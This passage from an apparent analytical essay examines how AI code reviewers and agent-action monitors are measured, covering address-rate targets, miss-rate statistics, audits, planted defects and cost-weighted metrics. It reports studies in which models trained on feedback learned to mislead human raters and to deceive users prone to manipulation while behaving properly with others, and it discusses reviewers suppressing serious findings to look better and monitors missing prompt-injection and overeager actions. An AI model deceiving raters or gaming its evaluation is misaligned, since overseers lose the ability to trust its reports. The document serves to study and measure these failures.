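OpenAI's later reviewer, built into Codex in 2025, has the developer's reaction in view from the start. To keep developers from abandoning a noisy reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise the following quantity:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is then worth posting when:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

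Suppose checking a comment counts as a loss of 1, and a false alarm adds a loss of 4. A bug is then worth reporting with at least 56% confidence if leaving it in would be a loss of 5, and with at least 5% confidence if it would be a loss of 100. These thresholds don't depend on whether the developer recognises the finding. If gains and losses are summed over every possible finding, suppressing a serious one that is probably true counts as a loss.

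The address rate can move the other way. Suppose a reviewer has 100 routine findings, of which 80 are real and would each save 5. Developers fix 60 of them. The reviewer also has ten serious findings, of which five are real and would each save 100, but developers recognise and fix only two.

| | Posts all findings | Posts only routine findings |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 110 | 100 |
| Comments that developers address | 62 | 60 |
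| Address rate | 56% | 60% |
| Value by OpenAI's formula | 690 | 220 |

Dropping the serious findings improves the address rate and destroys two thirds of the value. (The formula credits a correct finding even if the developer ignores it. If only fixed bugs count, the values fall to 290 and 120, and the order stays the same.)

The formula is harder to use as a measure than as an aim, because nobody knows how many of the unposted findings were true. OpenAI's published recall test has the same gap, since it covers only problems people had already identified. In daily use, OpenAI can measure the address rate and the share of positive reactions. Trębacz and colleagues do not say that they train the reviewer on either. In the talk, Trębacz mentioned signals from live use as a possible source of further training, but warned that relying on them could favour what is measurable over the worst cases.

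### The case for a quiet reviewer

OpenAI's concern about noise is serious, because a finding can't help if nobody reads it. If a reviewer catches 80% of serious flaws but developers read only half of its comments, at most 40% of the flaws get attention. A more selective reviewer that catches 60% and has 90% of its comments read does better, at 54%. Training a reviewer to be more selective can therefore increase how many serious flaws people fix, even as it lowers recall.

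A reviewer can leave out trivial comments and still report security problems. Trębacz and colleagues note that some correct comments have negative value, such as pointing out a typo in somebody's private research notebook. Cutting those comments leaves developers with more patience for warnings that are uncertain but important. An overall penalty for rejected comments does not distinguish between trivial comments and these warnings.

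Better evidence also eases the trade-off. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer can also raise q by attaching a failing test or working attack to its finding, much as GitHub's Security Lab does in its reports.

### Address rates as targets

Cursor has used the address rate, which it calls the resolution rate, as the main target for its code reviewer, Bugbot. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, the team changed Bugbot, tested whether the resolution rate rose, and released the change if it did. When Bugbot left its trial phase in July 2025, developers resolved 52% of the bugs it reported. Zhao treats the rest as false positives, which in the model's terms assumes that q is 1. Some of the unresolved reports may have been real bugs that developers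 misjudged, or knew about and chose not to fix.

*Building a better Bugbot* reports that about 40 major experiments raised the resolution rate from 52% to over 70% and more than doubled the number of resolved bugs per pull request. Together, these figures imply that Bugbot reported roughly 50% more bugs per pull request than before, which is good evidence that it did not simply learn to report fewer bugs. They don't show whether it reported more or fewer rare kinds of bug, because the count gives every resolved bug the same weight.

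Bugbot now also learns from individual projects. It creates rules for later reviews from downvotes, replies, and human reviewers' comments on problems it missed. Those comments act as a penalty for not reporting a problem, like m in the model, but only for misses that a person noticed.

Data from Kodus, which also sells AI code review, suggest which findings such a target would discourage. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) tracked 180,739 suggestions and counted one as implemented if a later commit changed the flagged lines. Developers implemented 38.2% of performance suggestions but only 31.2% of security ones, and critical findings had the lowest rate of any severity. Developers merged code without addressing 64% of critical flags. These figures include false alarms and risks that developers knowingly accepted, so the security suggestions may have been worse. Even so, a reviewer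 trained on this signal would learn to hold back security suggestions more than performance ones.

How often developers act on a comment also varies with its form. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. The best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included a ready-made code change. They acted less often on long and complex comments. A flaw that spans several files usually needs a long explanation and rarely has a one-line fix. In 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common reasons for not resolving them were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developers had designed the code that way on purpose. Developers were therefore probably right to reject many of the comments, though they can also be wrong about their own designs.

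The address rate depends on who wrote the code as well as on the finding. At OpenAI, comments on code written by Codex led to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for code written by people. Kodus found the reverse, with rates of 42.3% for pull requests that declared AI help and 31.1% for the others. A company that trained a reviewer on either rate would partly be training it on who wrote the code.

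Some measures give a reviewer a higher score for staying silent. OpenHands, which makes coding agents, defines its reviewer's precision as the share of suggestions that end up in the merged code. A pull request with no suggestions counts as perfect precision, because some changes need only approval (Wang and Smith, 2026, *The Verification Stack*). That is fair when the change is sound. But suppose OpenHands averages precision over pull requests, and developers take up 60% of the reviewer's suggestions on each of ten. If the reviewer had said nothing about four of them, its average precision would have been 76%. OpenHands also reports recall, the reviewer's share of all the suggestions that developers took up. Recall falls if a human reviewer raises the problem instead, but a serious flaw that everybody misses affects neither number. OpenHands uses these measures for evaluation and does not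 say that it trains on them.

GitHub has already moved away from this kind of target in code completion. According to its article *The road to better completions*, GitHub aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with the original Copilot, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how much of each accepted suggestion stays in the code. An early attempt at reinforcement learning then produced overlong completions padded with comments.

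None of these companies has published a test of whether pursuing higher address rates makes a reviewer stop reporting rare serious flaws. The model predicts this effect, and Composer's avoided edits and CriticGPT's omitted error types make it plausible.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Approval training could also make a model's mistakes harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote short programs. People with limited time judged whether the answers and programs were correct.

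Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, although the share of correct ones barely changed. On tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, their approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model made fewer of the common errors people look for, and its code was harder to read. Its wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote.

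If this happens in general, it is a problem for code review, because the remaining errors would be the ones reviewers tend to overlook. But the programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each task, not for human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. It correlated with the students' judgements nearly as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.59, against 0.63). When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model got more programs right and misled people far less.

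The effects were larger in the question-answering experiments, where the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training set-up caused much of this increase. The reward models were not given the story, so they could assess whether an argument sounded good but could not assess whether the answer was correct. The model in training was given only the opening of each story, which in nearly nine cases out of ten did not contain enough information to answer the question. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could earn a reward only by being persuasive.

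Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full stories, a newer model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped, disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern did not return. The original result must therefore have depended on the older model or the prompts, not just on the missing text.

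Wen and colleagues reply that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. People with little time can't check a long document either, and many companies shorten texts in training to save computing power. They didn't tell the models to deceive anyone and didn't reward them for deceiving people, so they still consider the deception unintended.

The criticism of the question-answering results is convincing. A person in a hurry can look something up in the story, which these reward models could not do, and the effect disappeared after modest improvements. The programming result is more credible. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the task descriptions had been cut short there too, but they did not rerun the experiment, and they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the programming result is based on ten students and only just reached statistical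 significance (p = 0.049). The question-answering replication also had no human judges, so it shows that the model stopped exploiting the reward model but not how people would have judged its answers.

Both teams accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They disagree about how strong its effect is when a company pays people to rate outputs with reasonable care. Address rates and thumbs-up reactions are a different kind of feedback because they come from users busy with their own work. Marcus Williams and Carroll had earlier studied user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chat models on the reactions of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly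 with everyone else, which made the manipulation harder to detect. A code reviewer trained on developers' reactions might learn which developers accept a plausible finding without checking it, though nobody has tested this.

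## Measuring a miss rate when defects are rare

Testing whether training makes a reviewer drop serious findings, or whether people would catch more of them, requires measuring the share of serious defects each reviewer misses. Small samples provide very little evidence about this. In the invented example, the AI caught four of ten serious defects and the human caught seven. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives p = 0.37, so a gap that large would not be unusual between two equally good reviewers.

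### How many defects a comparison needs

Suppose the two reviewers' true recalls are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, and each reviewer gets a separate sample of n serious defects. The usual formula for n is:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so equally good reviewers will appear to differ in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five.

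| True recalls | Serious defects per reviewer | Items per reviewer at 1 defect in 1,000 | Items per reviewer at the Linux rate (0.46%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | 42 | 42,000 | about 9,000 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 93,000 | about 20,000 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 356,000 | about 77,000 |

Comparing the reviewers takes fewer defects if both review the same items, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. If the AI catches 40% of defects and the human catches 70%, detecting the difference with separate samples takes 84 defects in total. With shared items, it takes about 45 if the reviewers' misses are unrelated, and about 24 if the human catches everything the AI catches.

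The same arithmetic applies to any rare group within a sample. *ProxyGuard* (2026) notes that finding 500 members of a group that makes up 2% of records may require screening about 25,000 records. A large audit can therefore contain too few examples of one kind of flaw to reliably estimate how often reviewers miss it.

If a reviewer catches all n known defects in a test, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. This is because a reviewer with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of missing none of them, which falls to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ n. A reviewer that catches all 30 defects in a test could therefore still have a miss rate of about one in ten.

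If there are some misses, Wilson's formula gives an interval that works reasonably well for small samples. Here p is the observed miss rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Auto mode missed 9 of the 52 real overeager actions, so p is 17.3%. The formula gives 19.6% plus or minus 10.2 points, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

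### Why checking the flags is not enough

These calculations assume that somebody knows where the defects are. In ordinary use, people check the items that the reviewer flagged and release the rest. Recall calculated from those checks is too high because it leaves out missed defects, an error called verification bias. In the invented example, people who checked only the AI's flags would find the four serious defects it caught but not the six it missed, and would calculate its recall as 100%. If one of the missed defects later caused an outage, the calculated recall would drop to 80%, still twice the true 40%.

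Checking more flagged items doesn't help measure the miss rate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on the flagged items alone can't put any useful limit on what a filter missed. Those labels would be the same even if every passed item were defective, so they can't rule that out.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from economics, where a language model labelled job postings as remote or not. A researcher who read a sample of the postings labelled "remote" would have found the labels almost always right and stopped checking. But the model had missed some remote postings, and those misses harmed the later analysis.

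OpenAI's recall test for its code reviewer has a milder form of the problem. It covers only bugs people had already identified, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether a new finding is correct. Those bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people had verified, so the test also leaves out any flaw the earlier reviewer missed. Successive models from one company may well have the same weaknesses.

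### Random audits of passed items

The direct remedy is to look for defects among the items that the reviewer passed:

1. Fix the reviewer's version, instructions and threshold, and decide how the audit will work.
2. Draw a random sample of passed items.
3. Have specialists examine each one far more thoroughly than a normal review would.
4. Use the number of defects they find to calculate an upper limit on the defect rate among all passed items.

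Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari report that finding no defects in 59 items shows with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 5%, and that finding none in 299 shows it is below 1%. Those limits are much too high for serious defects in code. If one change in a thousand has a serious defect, a sample of 299 changes will contain none about three times in four, and a reviewer that passed everything would then appear to have missed nothing.

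Calculating recall also requires the total number of defects, both caught and missed. If 1% of all items are defective and an audit shows that missed defects make up at most 0.5% of all items, the reviewer may still have missed half of the defects. The team therefore has to find out how many defects the reviewer caught, either by checking every flag or by auditing a sample of the flags too.

Suppose a reviewer flags 100 of 10,000 changes, and specialists confirm that seven of those have serious defects. The specialists then examine 2,970 of the 9,900 passed changes, or 30%, and find no serious defects. If eight defects remained among the passed changes, the audit would miss all of them about 6% of the time. If nine remained, it would miss all of them about 4% of the time. So even after nearly 3,000 deep reviews, we can say with 95% confidence only that the reviewer missed at most eight defects,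 which means its recall is at least 7 ÷ (7 + 8), or 47%.

A cleverer plan can't do much better if its guarantee has to hold wherever the misses are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any such audit must examine a number of passed items roughly proportional to N ÷ m, where N is the number of passed items and m is the number of misses the audit must rule out. This is true even if the audit chooses each item based on what it has already found.

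The method assumes that the specialists make no mistakes, but the experiments by Braz and colleagues give good reason to doubt this. If specialists find only half of the defects in the sample, the upper limit on the defect rate doubles. The method also fails if the team uses the audit to improve the reviewer and then cites the same audit as evidence for the new version, which needs a fresh sample.

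### Sampling risky items more heavily

Most passed items are harmless, so random audits waste much of the specialists' time. A team can instead give every passed item a risk score, group the items by score, and check a larger share of the items in the high-risk groups. It then weights each defect by one divided by its item's chance of being chosen, to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a reviewer has passed 100,000 changes, 60 of which contain serious defects. A risk score puts 10,000 changes in a high-risk group, which contains 50 of the 60 defects. A random audit of 2,000 changes would find about one defect. An audit of 1,000 changes from each group would find about five, nearly all of them high-risk. The second audit covers one in ten high-risk changes, so each defect found there counts as ten, which gives an estimate of 50 defects. Without this weighting, five defects in 2,000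 changes would suggest a defect rate about four times the true one.

A defect from the low-risk group counts as 90 defects in the estimate. About one audit in ten will include such a defect, which raises the estimate to around 140. The estimates average 60 over many audits, but a single audit can be far off.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this approach at Amazon. In one company data set, a model had misclassified 0.44% of 342,035 items. The researchers grouped the items by the model's prediction and version, then favoured items with high risk scores within each group. With 500 checks, the mean squared error of their estimate was about a sixth of that from random sampling. On two data sets where the model was wrong nearly 19% of the time, the mean squared error fell by only about 30% to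 40%. They estimated overall error rates, but the same weighting works for missed defects.

Every item must have some chance of selection, or the estimate omits part of the risk. The scores also have to be informative. On a small breast cancer data set, sampling high-scoring items more often without grouping them first did no better than random sampling. A reviewer's own uncertainty is a poor risk score if it was confident about its worst misses. The missing access check in libvirt looks harmless, so a model that passed it would probably also have given it a low risk score. Facts that don't depend on the reviewer, such as whether a change affects logins or payments, may work better.

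OpenAI has a related tool called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to select high-value data for safety evaluations. This selection helps a team find failures, but the share of failures among the selected cases is not a miss rate unless the team reweights the cases.

### Planting defects

Seeding means planting defects instead of searching for natural ones, so a test with 42 defects needs 42 altered changes, however rare natural defects are. The team writes a flaw into a realistic change, confirms that the flaw does real harm (with a working attack, for example), and sends the change through the normal queue among sound ones. The team counts a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted flaw, and it removes the flaw before release.

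Airports test their screeners with threat image projection software, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was artificial. The test is harmless because no real weapon is involved. The closest equivalent for AI agents is Anthropic's study of swapped permission prompts, which was just as harmless. Planting flaws in code is riskier because somebody could forget to remove one.

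The main assumption behind a seeded test is that planted defects are as hard to find as natural ones. They can be easier to find if they look out of place, or harder, as they were in OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments. A seeded test also measures recall only for the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant.

The number of flaws in each file also affects the measured miss rate. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on C files with different numbers of vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one but only 39% when each had nine, apparently because it stopped after reporting a few. Filling a file with seeds to save effort can therefore make an AI reviewer look much worse than it is in normal use. Frequent seeds would make human reviewers look better than they are, because of the low-prevalence effect.

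In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a seeded audit of 12 short Python exercises. They prepared a clean and a defective version of each exercise, all with a formal specification and a computer-checked proof. In the defective versions, the proof was valid but did not establish what the task required, for example because the specification was too weak or the proof was about a different program from the one supplied. GPT-5.6 Sol audited each version in a fresh session, without being told which ones were defective.

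The model accepted all 12 clean versions and found 10 of the 12 defects, a recall of 83% (95% interval 55% to 95%). Both misses occurred because the provider ran out of capacity and the model returned no report. Zhai and colleagues had decided in advance to count missing reports as failures. When they later allowed one retry for each, the model found both defects, raising recall to 100% (76% to 100%).

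Which figure is more useful depends on what happens when a review fails to run. If the change goes ahead anyway, a review that doesn't run is as bad as a miss, so 10 out of 12 is the better estimate. If the change waits, 12 out of 12 is better. Neither figure tells us much about any one kind of defect, because there were only three examples of each of the four kinds, and catching all three is compatible with a miss rate of 63%.

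### Replaying past incidents

Past incidents provide defects that are certainly real. A team traces each incident to the change that caused it, restores the project to its state at that time, removes anything written later, and runs the reviewer on the change. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) did this with 40 pull requests from one organisation. Each case changes recall by 2.5 percentage points, and a reviewer that caught half of them would have a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 65%.

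Replay assumes that known flaws resemble those still hidden. In this study, the known flaws came from bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), commissioned attacks on the company's own systems, and engineers' discoveries. Each source tends to turn up some kinds of flaw more than others. Like CR-Bench-v2, the set also leaves out flaws that human reviewers caught before the code was merged.

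A public incident may also be in the model's training data, so the model could be recalling the defect rather than detecting it. Yang and colleagues saw success rates nearly double when they restored the names of the affected programs. Using only incidents from after the model's training ended reduces this risk but leaves even fewer cases.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same capture-recapture method can estimate how many defects two reviewers missed. Both review the same items separately, and specialists confirm the findings. If the AI finds A defects, the human finds B, and C of these are the same, then:

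estimated total = A × B ÷ C

The human's findings serve as a sample of all the defects, so the share of them that the AI also found, C ÷ B, estimates the AI's recall.

Suppose a set of changes contains 100 serious defects, of which the AI finds 40 and the human finds 45. If their misses are unrelated, about 18 defects should appear in both sets of findings, and the estimate is correct. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 depend on unwritten rules that neither reviewer knows. All their findings then come from the other 60, and the overlap rises to about 30.

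| | Unrelated misses | 40 defects hidden from both |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the AI | 40 | 40 |
| Found by the human | 45 | 45 |
| Found by both | 18 | 30 |
| Estimated total (true total: 100) | 100 | 60 |
| Estimated recall of the AI (true recall: 40%) | 40% | 67% |

The shared blind spot removes 40 defects from the estimate, which makes the AI look much better than it is. Readers can't detect this error from the calculation alone, because two very good reviewers would also produce a large overlap. The estimated total can also be too high. This happens if the AI mostly finds injection flaws and the human mostly finds access-control flaws, because the overlap is then small.

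With more than two reviewers, a team can use the Chao1 estimator to estimate the total number of defects, including those no reviewer found. It adds to the number of distinct findings the square of the number found exactly once, divided by twice the number found exactly twice, so many single sightings suggest that much remains unseen. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) applies the estimator to a collection of documents. Of 391 distinct documents, 336 were found once and 51 twice, which gives an estimate of 391 + 336² ÷ (2 × 51), or about 1,498. Extra reviewers help only if they have different weaknesses, and repeated runs of one model share most of their weaknesses.

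*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) applies a similar idea to bugs that users encounter. It estimates the probability that the next encounter will involve an undiscovered bug by dividing the number of bugs seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. The estimate tends to be slightly high. This method suits crashes and other faults that users meet by accident, but it is less suitable for vulnerabilities because attackers look for flaws that ordinary users would never meet.

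### What to report about an AI reviewer

A recall figure is hard to interpret without the number of defects it was measured on. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review's recall on constructed overreach is 90.3%, but they don't give a case count. The 95% interval would be 75% to 97% if Auto-review caught 28 of 31 cases, but 88% to 92% if it caught 903 of 1,000.

The choice of cases can matter just as much. Auto-review's recall on prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a file or web page are meant to take over the agent, was 99.3% for three kinds of attack. It was 90.2% when the test also included other categories, such as destructive deletion and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because they were not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. That may be right, but readers could judge it better if OpenAI separated the results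 by severity.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) asks for similar detail from companies that announce vulnerabilities found by AI, including the severity of the findings, the number of runs and denominators as well as numerators. For an AI reviewer, the essential figures are recall at each level of severity, the number of defects at that level, where those defects came from, and the interval. Some of the results discussed so far would look like this:

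| Defects | Source | Number | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands, auto mode | planted in test sessions | 1,053 | 89% | 87% to 91% |
| Overeager actions, auto mode | real staff sessions | 52 | 83% | 70% to 91% |
| Logic vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.7 in Antaeus | known flaws in real projects | 35 | 57% (best of three runs) | 41% to 72% |
| Faulty specifications and proofs, Zhai and colleagues | planted in short exercises | 12 | 83% | 55% to 95% |

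None of these studies graded its defects by severity, so the table can't show recall at each severity level. The intervals also account only for sampling error. Testing a reviewer on a thousand planted commands gives a narrow interval for its recall on planted commands, but its recall on natural ones could lie well outside that interval.

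## Weighting missed defects by their cost

A team that has measured how many defects two reviewers miss still has to choose between them. In the invented example, the AI caught 200 more routine defects than the human but missed three more serious ones. Weighing those differences against each other takes an exchange rate, and the usual way to set one is to give each kind of error a cost. A reviewer's expected cost is the sum, over all kinds of error, of how often the error happens times what it costs:

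expected cost = (frequency of error 1 × its cost) + (frequency of error 2 × its cost) + …

Costs can be measured in any unit, as long as they all use the same one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that wasted time or the severity of an illness works as well as money. Only the ratios between costs affect the choice of reviewer, because multiplying every cost by ten doesn't change which reviewer has the lower total cost.

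### Pricing the invented example

Suppose a missed routine defect costs 1 and a missed serious defect costs K. The AI missed 100 routine defects and six serious ones, for a total cost of 100 + 6K. The human missed 300 routine defects and three serious ones, for a total cost of 300 + 3K. The totals are equal when 3K = 200, so the break-even ratio of serious to routine cost is about 67.

| Cost of a serious miss, in routine misses (K) | Cost of the AI's misses | Cost of the human's misses | Cheaper reviewer |
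|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 303 | AI |
| 10 | 160 | 330 | AI |
| 67 | about 500 | about 500 | neither |
| 100 | 700 | 600 | human |
| 1,000 | 6,100 | 3,300 | human |

The first row corresponds to overall recall, which weights every miss equally. If a routine defect takes an hour to repair later, the human becomes the better choice once the harm from a serious miss exceeds 67 hours of work, or about eight working days. A short outage might do less harm than that, but a leak of customer records would do far more.

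False alarms also have a cost. Suppose the AI wrongly flags 5% of the 8,990 sound items and the human 2%, and each false alarm costs a tenth as much as a routine miss. This adds about 45 to the AI's cost and 18 to the human's, and the break-even ratio falls to about 58. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm cost as much as a routine miss, the human would be cheaper no matter how much a serious miss cost.

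The break-even ratio is also no more reliable than the counts behind it. If the AI had missed five serious defects and the human four, the ratio (ignoring false alarms) would have been 200. If the AI had missed seven and the human two, it would have been 40. Ten serious defects are too few to choose between the reviewers unless the true K is very low or very high.

### When a reviewer should flag

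Expected cost also determines the best threshold for a single reviewer. Suppose an item has a defect with probability p, a miss costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_false. Passing the item has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, counting a correct flag as free. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

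p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a missed defect cost the same, the reviewer should flag only what is more likely than not to be defective, which minimizes the number of errors. In the example, a false alarm costs 0.1 and a missed routine defect costs 1, so the reviewer should flag a suspected routine defect when its probability is above 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). If a missed serious defect costs 67, the reviewer should flag a suspected serious defect when its probability is above 0.15% (0.1 ÷ 67.1).

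A correct flag also has a cost, because somebody has to read it and fix the problem. C_miss should therefore be how much more a miss costs than a correct flag. OpenAI's value formula counts the cost of checking separately and gives the same rule when that cost is zero.

The best threshold can differ from item to item. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20 because it may prevent more fraud. If the bank approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. It will then refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate.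 By the same reasoning, a code reviewer should need less evidence to flag a change to a payment system than to flag a change to an internal dashboard.

The rule works only if p is calibrated. A reviewer trained on a set where half the items were defective will greatly overestimate p when defects are rare. Elkan proves a formula that corrects for this, assuming only the base rate has changed. With a balanced training set, the formula multiplies the reviewer's odds by the odds of a defect at the new base rate. A reviewer that is 90% sure gives odds of nine to one. At a base rate of one in a thousand, those become 9 × (1 ÷ 999), or about 0.009 to one, which is a probability of 0.9%. In the example, that is too low to report a routine defect but six times the threshold for reporting a serious one.

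### The price of auto mode's second look

The same calculation can be done with the error rates measured for auto mode. Its fast filter alone has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. The full pipeline, which adds the reasoning step, lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the filter alone would block about 849 harmless ones and miss 0.7 of the ten dangerous ones. The full pipeline would block 40 harmless ones and miss 1.7 dangerous ones. The filter alone therefore catches one more dangerous action for roughly every 780 extra false alarms. The full pipeline is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

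The general condition for the full pipeline to be cheaper, with b as the base rate of dangerous actions, is:

C_miss ÷ C_false < (0.085 − 0.004) ÷ (0.17 − 0.066) × (1 − b) ÷ b

If one action in a hundred is dangerous, the break-even ratio drops to about 77. Anthropic has not published this base rate, and a tenfold error in that rate matters as much as a tenfold error in the costs.

Two further options, running no classifier at all and blocking everything, complete the comparison. At one dangerous action in a thousand, the cheapest choice depends on the cost ratio as follows:

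| Cost of a missed dangerous action, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| under 5 | no classifier |
| 5 to 780 | full pipeline |
| 780 to about 13,900 | fast filter alone |
| over 13,900 | block every action |

(In practice, the last row means not letting the agent act without supervision.)

Anthropic says a false alarm leads to a single retry, in which the agent usually finds another way to do the job. If each retry wastes one minute, 780 of them waste 13 hours. An accidentally deleted branch that a colleague can restore is a smaller loss than that, so the full pipeline is the better choice for such accidents. A wiped production database is a larger loss. But false alarms from the filter alone would often be more disruptive than a retry, because Claude Code stops and asks the user after twenty blocks in a session. At the filter's false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach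 that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at the full pipeline's rate of 0.4%.

The break-even figures are rough because the error rates come from different data sets. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its staff and misses on 52 overeager ones, so the two miss rates differ by only five or six actions. On the 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the filter alone missed 1.8% and the full pipeline 5.7%. Those rates give a break-even ratio of about 2,070 at a base rate of one in a thousand. The ratio is higher because the reasoning step raises the miss rate by less on this data set, so a miss would have to do much more harm to justify removing the step.

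### What common metrics imply about costs

Researchers seldom state what errors cost, but their choice of metric usually implies an assumption about it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that several standard metrics average the extra cost of a classifier's errors, and differ only in how they weight the possible ratios between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. Accuracy puts all the weight on the ratio where the two cost the same. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and at two of them more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

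*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) adjusts accuracy by weighting each item by how serious an error on it would be. In its example, a fifth of the items are positive and a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. Without the weights, a classifier that never flags anything is 80% accurate, and one that catches three quarters of the positives is 65% accurate. With the weights, they score about 30% and 71%, respectively.

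**Severity-weighted recall** gives each defect a weight and divides the weight caught by the total weight. The weights fix how much worse one kind of miss is than another, and false alarms don't affect the score. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), which compares AI comments on research papers with those of human reviewers, counts a major concern as three minor ones. In the invented example, a weight of three on serious defects gives the AI 88.5% and the human 70%. The human matches the AI only at a weight of 67, the break-even ratio found above. When serious defects are this rare, a small weight like three can't offset a large lead on routine ones.

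Even small weights can reverse a close result. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models on 150 code changes, 100 of them with planted bugs. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on F1, by 0.365 to 0.343. When critical bugs counted four times as much as medium ones and low-severity bugs half as much, Sonnet won by 0.543 to 0.485. Sonnet had missed 17 more bugs, but a larger share of its findings were correct. The paper advises practitioners to use smaller models, but its weighted score favors the larger one. A critical bug surely does more harm than eight low-severity ones, so the weighted result deserves at least as much attention as the unweighted one.

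Many code review scores leave out severity. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) combines recall, precision and six other terms into one score for each pull request, then weights each pull request by the logarithm of one plus the number of human comments. A pull request whose only comment is about a serious vulnerability therefore counts less than a quarter as much as one with twenty comments about style.

**F-beta**, the general form of F1, has a setting β that makes recall matter more than precision:

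F = (1 + β²) × caught ÷ ((1 + β²) × caught + β² × missed + false alarms)

The exchange rate between catches and false alarms depends on the F score as well as on β, although the formula seems to count a miss as β² false alarms. One more catch leaves F unchanged if it comes with (1 + β² − F) ÷ F more false alarms. For Haiku's F1 of 0.365, that is about 4.5 false alarms per catch. On the real pull requests alone, its F1 was 0.066, and the rate is about 29. The rate therefore differs between good and bad reviewers, even though the damage a bug does doesn't depend on who reviews it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and found that only F1 failed both of their tests. The tests were whether the true probabilities would get the best expected score, and whether the measure either leaves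 out the consequences of errors or handles them properly.

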